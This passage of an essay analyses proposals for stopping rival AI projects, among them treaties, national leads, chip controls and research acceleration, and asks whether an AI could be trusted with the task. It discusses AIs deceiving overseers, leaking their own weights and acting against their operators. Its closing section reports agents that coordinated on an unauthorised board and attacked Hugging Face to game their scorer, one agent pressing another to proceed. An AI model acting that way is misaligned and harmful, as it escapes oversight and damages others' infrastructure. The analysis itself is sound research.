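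Yudkowsky now argues publicly for a treaty instead. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes that states gather all specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, and they would announce this policy well in advance so that nobody provoked a strike by mistake. He still insists that half measures are useless. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, he argues, because the remaining projects would reach the same result slightly later. Unlike his earlier position, the treaty would bind everyone, including the leading project, and nobody would have to build a powerful AI first to enforce it.

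### An American project

Aschenbrenner instead wants the lead first and the treaty afterwards. In his *Situational Awareness* (2024), the leader is the United States, heading an alliance of democracies. He expects the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can be trusted with superintelligence. He thinks it will probably do this by drawing the big AI and cloud companies into a joint venture under something like defence contracts.

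An early treaty seems fanciful to Aschenbrenner because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret crash programme to build more would not have gained it much. In AI, a few months' lead might be decisive, and a country that secretly broke the agreement could win everything. So he thinks the United States should offer its adversaries, including China, non-interference and shared benefits only once they can see that they are going to lose. In return, they would accept what he calls a regime of nonproliferation.

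Besides China, he wants the regime to stop North Korea, Iran and terrorists, who he worries could steal the software and use it to develop biological weapons. He sets no end date for the regime.

In this plan, the alliance uses its lead both to make the adversaries accept the deal and to slow down when safety requires it. Aschenbrenner speaks of "cashing in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He considers two years a healthy lead and says that two months would leave no margin. But any time the alliance uses to slow down shortens the lead it can bargain with. If it starts two years ahead and pauses for six months, it has about eighteen months left. An alliance that starts only six months ahead has to choose between safety and leverage, and the leading American companies would probably be tempted to choose leverage.

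Aschenbrenner presents nuclear weapons as the precedent. The United States, backed by its military power, offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, and he calls this the only path that anyone has shown to work. Yudkowsky draws on the same history in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, but stresses that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of that regime despite hating each other, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. Aschenbrenner thus attributes the regime to one side's superiority, while Yudkowsky attributes it to a fear that both sides shared, which didn't require either to win first. The history partly supports both readings. When the main treaty opened for signature in 1968, the United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but both had forces that could survive a first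 strike, so each had good reason to fear a war.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence. This means AI at least as good as people at every kind of intellectual work. The commission also suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in the defence supply system. The American government and its contractors would form the leading project, and they would be racing against China.

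The commission's recommendation covers winning the race to build advanced AI, but not stopping China from building the same thing a year later. The original Manhattan Project did not stop other countries from building the bomb either, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. A government could carry out the recommendation in full and still have to decide whether and how to stop its rivals.

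### An entente of democracies

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) goes further in describing what the winners should do with their advantage. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent.

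Amodei's coalition would prevent rivals from building advanced AI by bargaining with them, backed by the possibility of force. It would not have to destroy any data centres if its offer were good enough and the consequences of refusing it bad enough. The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's deal, though Amodei puts more weight on winning over third countries and spreading democracy, and less on formal inspections. He sets no end date for the arrangement and hopes that the democracies' advantage might last.

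The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan, though meant to protect the United States, is against American security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He says some of the plan's supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His main worry is that nobody knows how to control such an AI, so a coalition could win the race to build it and then lose control of it.

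### Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei's company, Anthropic, returned to the subject in May 2026 with *2028*, which describes two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in that year. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them so quickly in its economy and armed forces that the remaining gap hardly matters.

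To get the better outcome, Anthropic asks governments for three things:

1. They should close the loopholes in export controls, including smuggled chips, gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, and the use of American chips in data centres outside China.
2. They should punish and deter "distillation attacks", in which a company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American AI provider, collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them.
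3. They should promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

When Anthropic published the paper, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed it.

Anthropic shares the entente's aim of a democratic lead and still treats chips as the main lever, but it no longer describes a moment at which the adversaries give up competing. It objects to the word "race" because the contest for advantage has no finishing line. It wants democracies to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, to write the rules for AI while they are ahead, and to talk with Chinese experts about safety, which it expects to go better if the United States has a large lead. In this scenario, China still builds the same systems a year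 or two later, and nobody sabotages its data centres or forbids it to train large models.

Some of the evidence in the paper would support a harsher policy than the one it recommends. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a reason to choose unflattering examples. If the worry is that a careless developer will cause a catastrophe, a delay until 2030 only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to improve the developer's habits or the world's defences.

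The paper also treats the democracies as a single competitor. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, a few American companies share the lead. They would face the same prisoner's dilemma over slowing down as today's leading companies, however far behind China is. The coalition can use its lead for safety only if its members slow down together.

How far the plan stops short of prevention depends on how fast AI advances. At today's pace, a country 12 months behind is still a competitor. If capability doubled every month, that country's AI would be about 4,000 times less capable than the leader's. A government that far behind might have its own AI industry and still be unable to refuse what the leader asked of it. Anthropic expects the American advantage to compound, as more chips lead to better algorithms and better AI helps to build its successor.

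### Staying ahead, slowing rivals and shutting them out

These proposals have three different aims. The first is for the leader to build advanced AI before its rivals and stay ahead of them. The second is to slow rivals down, so that they build it later than they otherwise would. The third is to keep rivals from building it at all for as long as the restriction holds, and only this third aim is prevention in the full sense.

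A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because its rival slows down, so staying ahead is easy to confuse with slowing rivals. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028 and its rival would reach it that July. If the leader hires more people and gets there in July 2027, its lead doubles from six months to a year. The rival still gets there in July 2028, but the world has six months less to prepare for the first dangerous system. If the leader instead cuts off the rival's chips and delays it until January 2029, the lead also grows to a year, but the first dangerous system still arrives in January 2028.

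A speaker can introduce all three with the same argument: AI will soon be enormously powerful, others are less careful or less democratic, and "we" must therefore win. But what the leader should do depends on which danger the speaker has in mind. If the danger is that an authoritarian government will dominate the world, staying far enough ahead may be sufficient, because a weaker rival cannot dominate anyone. If the danger is that a single careless project could kill everyone, being ahead of that project does not in itself prevent this.

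Slowing rivals helps in that case, but only modestly. A rival that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in each year it operates, as in the earlier illustration, runs a 9.6 per cent risk over ten years. If the leader delays this rival by two years, it operates for only eight of the ten, and the risk falls to 7.7 per cent. The delay helps much more if people use it to build defences or agree on a treaty, but most of the benefit then comes from the defences or the treaty.

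Aschenbrenner pursues the aims one after another, starting with the lead and ending with a nonproliferation regime, and he invokes both dangers. The congressional commission wanted only to be first. The case for export controls is an argument for slowing rivals, and someone who accepts it would need a further argument before supporting an attack on a rival's data centres.

| Proposal | Who acts | Against whom | Means | When it ends | Aim |
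|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | A superintelligence that a small team builds | Anyone humanity would want stopped | Whatever humanity's wishes support | When those wishes call for something else | Shutting out, by implication |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | A mildly superhuman AI | Developers of any technology that threatens its work | Surveillance and robots | After 200 years at most, but renewable | Shutting out |
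| Altman's first machine | An AI under government rules | Other superhuman AI projects | Detection only | No date | Warning |
| Melting all GPUs | Whoever has the AI | Every AI developer | Microscopic machines | Unclear | Shutting out |
| Aschenbrenner's project | The United States and its allies | China, rogue states, terrorists | A two-year lead, then a deal | No date | Staying ahead, then shutting out |
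| The commission's programme | The US government and contractors | China | Money and priority in supply | When the AI exists | Staying ahead |
| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | Authoritarian adversaries | Chip controls, military superiority, shared benefits | No date | Staying ahead and slowing, then a bargain |
| Anthropic's democratic lead | The United States and its allies | China | Chip controls, limits on distillation, exports | No finishing line | Staying ahead and slowing |

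## How a lead of months could become the power to stop others

Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead, and Anthropic hopes that American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Nobody has a lead that long today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026), an essay by a researcher at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also describe companies that swap places on the leaderboards every month.

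Chinese developers are further behind, though not by years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. The AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind even if the United States has five times the compute. One reason is that many companies and other users share each country's chips, so no single project has the whole national advantage in compute.

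A lead of a few months leaves little time to stop every rival in the world. The argument that it could be enough depends on what happens to that lead when AI takes over AI research.

### How faster research widens a lead

The leading project in Cotra's essay is a company. It is a few months ahead when it reaches what she calls AI research parity, roughly the point at which AI does AI research as well as people do. It can then put an enormous number of AI researchers to work while its competitors still depend mostly on people. If research speeds up enough, the company may develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's before they reach parity themselves. The other companies' AIs would then be useless for defence, and the public might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Cotra thinks the company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop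 weapons that threaten the American armed forces. (One of her readers thought it much more likely that the government would nationalise the companies first, in which case the leading project would be a state.)

Suppose the leader reaches parity three months before its nearest rival, and the leader's research then runs *m* times faster than before. By the time the rival reaches parity, the leader has made progress that would have taken 3*m* months at the old pace. That is six months if *m* is 2, and two and a half years if *m* is 10. The rival's research then speeds up too. If *m* stays the same, the rival remains three calendar months behind, and the gap in progress stops growing.

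The size of the leader's advantage depends on how capability grows. Let *C*(*t*) be the leader's capability at time *t*, and let the rival follow the same path *L* months later. The leader is then *C*(*t*)/*C*(*t* − *L*) times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every *D* months, this ratio is 2^(*L*/*D*), which does not depend on *t*. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival this year and still will be in ten years.

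If growth is slower than exponential, the rival catches up in relative terms. A project that gains one unit of capability a month is twice as capable in month six as a rival three months behind, but only 1.14 times as capable in month 24. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's relative advantage grows. The table shows a case in which the rival stays three months behind, the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

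| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

In theory, the leader's capability becomes infinite in month 12, but something, perhaps a shortage of chips, would slow its growth before then. The rival would then start to catch up again, so the leader's advantage is greatest for a short time around the slowdown.

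The two projects might also progress at different speeds. If the leader keeps its best AI for its own researchers and works twice as fast as before, while the rival continues at the old pace, the lead grows each month by what used to be a month of progress. AI companies currently sell access to most of their models, so competitors' engineers can use them too.

The same reasoning applies to countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless the world agrees to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary progress.

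Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting depends partly on growth rates. If a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows at the same rate as everyone else, its share stays at a quarter. If its economy doubles every year and everyone else's doubles every two years, it produces half of the world's output after about three years and 90 per cent after nine and a half. These growth rates are invented, but they show that a country needs to grow faster than the others for years to reach such a large share. A head start of seven months is not enough if the others then grow just as fast.

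### Is research speeding up?

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

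The estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A three-month lead could therefore be worth from a little over three months to almost nine months of progress at the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot narrow this range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

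An intelligence explosion requires faster research to make research faster still, so a single doubling of speed is not enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that it is compounding (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024). On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading edge of the field is not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models later. On this reading, OpenAI's jump gave it a temporary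 lead that Anthropic's jump ended, and neither company was pulling further and further ahead.

OpenAI's own data look more dramatic. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

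Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once and used compute it could not exploit before. The timing fits, because the change coincides with a model that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out. A backlog of this kind can put a company ahead for a few months, but the gains end once the backlog is used up.

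Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies' models could therefore have the same loss but quite different abilities.

A feedback loop needs AI that can find better ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly for Epoch AI. They chose a recent training method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to invent one that worked as well. The models could use thousands of dollars' worth of computer time for experiments, but the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human-designed method's improvement. The test was an early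 version and covered only one method, so a different problem might have given a different result.

Data from everyday work also suggest caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete at OpenAI and Google with the lengths people had extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

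All this is compatible with METR's estimate. AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments while people still decide what to try. But the work AI cannot speed up limits the overall pace. If AI does four-fifths of the work 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole runs only 4.8 times faster. For research to run ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of the work, including training runs that now take months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence therefore supports an *m* of around 2, which may rise, but nobody has yet observed one close to 10.

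### Theft and imitation

A lead also shrinks when rivals get hold of the leader's work. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the leading American companies could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of these companies. Arbel and Tokson cite at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and think that others may have gone undetected. Stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much more damaging than stolen documents. AI companies keep their weights in networked commercial data centres, which are easier to break into than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

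If a rival steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to get it running, the lead shrinks to one month, even if it was two years before. The lead may then grow again if the rival has less compute. If the leader's research runs ten times faster than today's, even a one-month lead is worth ten months of progress at today's pace. A very fast leader can therefore stay well ahead despite an occasional theft, but not if a spy sends home every new version, because the rival is then never more than a month behind.

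A misaligned AI could also end the leading project's advantage by leaking itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its own code, with instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose.

Rivals can learn a lot without stealing anything. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also copy a model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Amodei partly accepts this point, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field.

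Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. Few have managed to copy stealth aircraft or the most advanced chipmaking machines, because these depend on factories, huge investments and skills engineers learn on the job. But AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers. A leader could reduce this spread by releasing nothing, as Cotra's company might, but it would then have no customers to pay for its compute.

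Arbel and Tokson conclude that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves, unless self-improvement has exponential returns. Diminishing returns would support their conclusion, because the ratio of the leader's capabilities to a rival's would then fall. But if growth accelerated for even a few months, the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

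The leader can do more in that time if it doesn't need to build anything. Suppose again that it is three months ahead and its research runs ten times faster than before. It would have two and a half years' worth of new designs, but its factories would have had only three months to make them. It could use nearly all of the extra research in a plan to disable rival data centres with software, but not in one that required a new fleet of drones or a missile shield, unless AI sped up manufacturing as well. Arbel and Tokson expect the bottlenecks to be in hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and think China may have the advantage in some of these.

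Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a government that wants to stop a nuclear-armed rival by force. Rendall and colleagues explain that some analysts fear a superior AI could find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to such schemes. A state worried about its launchers could, for example, move them more often, build more of them or add decoys.

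Having many launchers helps the defender. If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent requires a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An AI that took over the command system might disable all of them together, but Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt this way. The attacker also has to succeed on the first attempt, because it cannot rehearse against the real weapons.

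Rendall and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is beside the point, because speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also reply to Fearon, who complains that nobody can define something they cannot conceive of, that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. That is a fair reply to anyone certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives a government no reason to risk its cities on the assumption that deterrence will fail, particularly if its evidence comes from the AI that proposes the attack.

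A company that only wants to stop other American companies can ignore all this. Even a government that wants to stop China could disable China's data centres and leave its missiles alone, but it would then be relying on China not to use them.

### How large a lead, and how to recognise it

Before its rivals catch up, the leader has to check that its AI is aligned, prepare the means of stopping them, decide to use those means and carry out the plan. If the checks take three months, the preparations two and the decision one, a government with a seven-month lead has one month left to act. A company with a three-month lead would use up its whole lead on the checks. AI might shorten the preparations a great deal, but it would do less to shorten ministers' debate over whether to act.

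People disagree most about how long the checks would take. Amodei believes that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group estimates from its modelling that barring companies from using each new model for AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. A seven-month lead could cover that delay, but nobody today, including the United States, has a lead anywhere near long enough to cover many years of slowdown.

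For a leader that wants to act alone, a lead of a few months would be enough only if its research ran many times faster than it does now, it trusted its AI after brief checks, its plan worked mainly through software, and nobody was stealing its newest models. Against a nuclear-armed state, it would also need a way to disarm that state or good reason to think that the state would not retaliate. If the checks take years, or the plan requires new factories, the lead has to be years long too.

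The leader also has to notice when it has such a lead. Anthropic has tried to define one relevant threshold in advance, the point at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that it had already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a project takes four months to agree that its research has sped up, it may have used up its whole lead over the next American company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving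 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, so a speed-up may also become harder to notice.

A project that measures its own progress perfectly still can't work out its lead without knowing what its rival has. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government, nor the companies in either country, have much incentive to reveal their progress or their limits, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until some development exposes it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz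 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Mistakes about a rival's position also become more serious as research speeds up. If capability doubles once a year, a leader that underestimates its rival's progress by two months faces a rival about 12 per cent more capable than it expects. If capability doubles every month, the rival is four times as capable as the leader expects.

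## Whether the AI could be trusted with the task

A leading project that recognises its advantage in time must still decide what to ask its AI to do. The most modest request would be a single narrow job, such as disabling other people's chips. An AI with only that job would not need to know what makes a good society, and its builders could leave all larger questions to people. If a narrow job needs less alignment than a general one, a project with a lead of months might have time to align an AI well enough to do it.

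### Too weak to help or too strong to be harmless

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that weakness can't be what makes the AI safe for this task, because a weak AI couldn't stop any rivals. His example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one wouldn't stop a rival that catches up six months later.

A "pivotal weak act" would be a task that is safe to give to a weak AI and would still keep every other project from building a dangerous one. People cannot work out how to do this themselves, because the other developers are about as capable as the leader and do not want to be stopped. The AI must therefore find a method that people were nowhere near finding, and Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to do this could also find ways to kill people. He knows of no act that avoids this problem and sees no reason why one should exist.

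He also doubts that builders can give an AI the one dangerous skill and no others. An AI that can invent machines to destroy chips can invent other machines, just as any method that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the features that keep it from melting down.

Developers train an AI by repeatedly letting it try something, scoring the result and adjusting the AI. They cannot do this with the real task, because a bad enough failure would kill them, and other people would notice the attempts to destroy the world's GPUs long before training was finished. The AI has to learn good behaviour in safe exercises and then keep to it in a dangerous situation that it has never met. Some faults may appear only there. For example, testing an AI that is too weak to deceive its overseers will not show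 whether a stronger version would try.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't expect current methods to meet even that standard.

The dilemma is worst for a company acting alone. A government can do part of the work without powerful AI, by passing laws, inspecting data centres and threatening force. The treaty Yudkowsky now advocates relies on such means. A government might use AI only to analyse the inspectors' data, which a fairly weak system could do. But laws, inspections and threats may not stop a nuclear-armed rival that refuses to cooperate, and a government that turned to a powerful AI for help would face the same dilemma as the company.

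The task might also be easier than Yudkowsky's example implies, because an AI could sabotage rival projects by hacking them. Nobody can yet build microscopic machines that hunt for GPUs, but AI models can already break into real computer systems. An AI capable of this sabotage could be well short of superintelligence. But its developers would have prepared it to attack some of the world's best-protected computers, so they could not rely on it being too weak to harm them.

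### From one act to a government

A narrow job also has to end, and it is hard to see when this one would. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects AI to advance gradually enough that the first very capable systems could not build chip-destroying machines. Those systems would have to break into existing projects and sabotage them, then monitor the world closely enough to prevent new ones. The sabotage might take a week, but the monitoring would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted to build AI.

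Governments that had lost their data centres would treat the leader as an attacker and start to rebuild, so it would need to defend itself against their armed forces, take over those governments or persuade them to support it. Somebody would also have to decide which chips hospitals could keep, how large a computer could be and who would hear appeals. The narrow job was supposed to avoid the need for an AI with good judgement about politics and fairness, but an AI that enforced such decisions across the whole planet would need that judgement.

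Leaving chip-destroying machines in place permanently would not avoid this, because engineers would soon design chips that fell outside the machines' definition of a GPU. If the AI revised the definition each time, it would be making policy again.

The longer the halt must last, therefore, the more governing the task involves. A halt of a year or two, like the one Buterin would keep in reserve, might need little more than a list of data centres and an end date. A leader that wants to prevent dangerous AI permanently has to anticipate every future way of building it.

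### Obedience or conscience

The AI that carries out the plan could follow its operators' instructions or act on values of its own. Herd expects the AI to obey at first, partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. He also thinks an obedient AI is easier to build, and that its operators can correct their mistakes as they go.

An obedient AI leaves power with whoever gives it orders. In a company, that means the executives, or perhaps one executive to whom the AI is secretly loyal. In a government, it means the officials with access to the AI, and in a coalition, it means whichever member runs it. Everyone else has to rely on those people's restraint, because the AI won't refuse their orders.

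An AI with its own values can refuse a bad order, which shifts power from its operators to the AI itself and to whoever chose its values. One reader of Herd's essay objected that nobody could undo the choice if the values turned out to be wrong, that people disagree about which values are right, and that even good values could have unforeseen consequences. Another reader hoped to give AIs an "artificial conscience" that would still let people switch them off.

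The first reader then raised a difficulty specific to prevention. If humanity supports stopping dangerous projects, a conscientious AI can help. If humanity opposes it, the AI must either let the projects continue or fight humanity, in which case people would no longer see it as good. This oversimplifies a little, since humanity rarely supports or opposes anything as a whole, and police officers with good consciences enforce laws that some people reject. But it does show that a leader cannot count on a conscientious AI to stop rivals against strong and widespread opposition.

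Such an AI might also act before anyone asked it to. If it cares a great deal about preventing catastrophe and sees a reckless project nearing completion, it may stop that project whatever its developer has decided. The leader would then have decided whether to stop rivals when it chose the AI's values, perhaps years earlier and without realising it.

Some researchers think current models have quite good values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger writes that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude's. He is still very worried about the alignment of future models, which are the ones that could carry out a prevention plan.

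Herd hopes that the first groups with very capable AIs would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely and have their obedient AIs enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use the same AIs to work out how to give an AI good values, and would launch an independent AI with those values before somebody ruthless took control. This gives researchers more time to solve the harder problem of giving an AI good values, but until the independent AI is launched, nobody has authority over the people who give the obedient AIs their orders.

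### Rules against seizing power

The leading companies' published rules require their models to obey, but within limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A Claude model that followed it would therefore refuse if Anthropic asked for such help.

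OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the model within them. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this value would have reason to object to a plan that decided the future of AI for everyone else.

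A model that obeyed such rules might or might not refuse to stop the leader's rivals, depending on who is asking and how they intend to do it. Suppose a company asks its model to break into competitors' data centres and keep them from rebuilding. Claude should refuse such a request, because the company would be committing crimes to gain control of a technology that everyone needs, and no court or electorate could easily reverse the result. If a legislature bans large training runs and its inspectors ask a model to help them find violations, the model can help, because nobody is seizing power.

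An attack by one government on another country's AI project is harder to classify. It might be legal under the attacker's own laws, while the country it hits might consider it an act of aggression. The model would have to judge what counts as legitimate, and states disagree about that. A coalition acting under a treaty would be the most likely to get its AI's help, and a company acting in secret would be the least likely.

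A developer that still wanted its model to help could try to write an exception to the rule. Exempting itself would remove the rule where it matters most, because no one is better placed to misuse a model than the company that trains it. An exception for emergencies, such as a reckless project weeks from completion, could also be abused, because the model would learn about the emergency mainly from its operators, and an operator who wanted power could forge the evidence. An exception that required a legislature's vote or a treaty body's order would be harder to abuse, if the model could verify that the vote or order was genuine.

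Even a carefully worded exception might teach the model more than the developer intended. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their rules before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed. If a clause permits the model to seize power for a good enough cause, the model might conclude that it may break its other rules for good causes too. This is speculative, but a developer would need to rule it out before relying on the model.

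It is also hard to teach a model how to handle a request as unusual and difficult as one to stop every other AI project on Earth. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

A company that writes its model's rules can change them or train a new model without them. The rule against seizing power therefore protects best against a sudden order from someone who has no time to retrain the model. It protects less against a developer that plans ahead, though that developer would have to test the new model from the beginning while its rivals caught up. The rule also works only if models follow it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution’s ideals".

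### What the summer of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and intended each AI agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored, because many had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

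Some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent that thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The agent paused, but another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer that the scorer would accept, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

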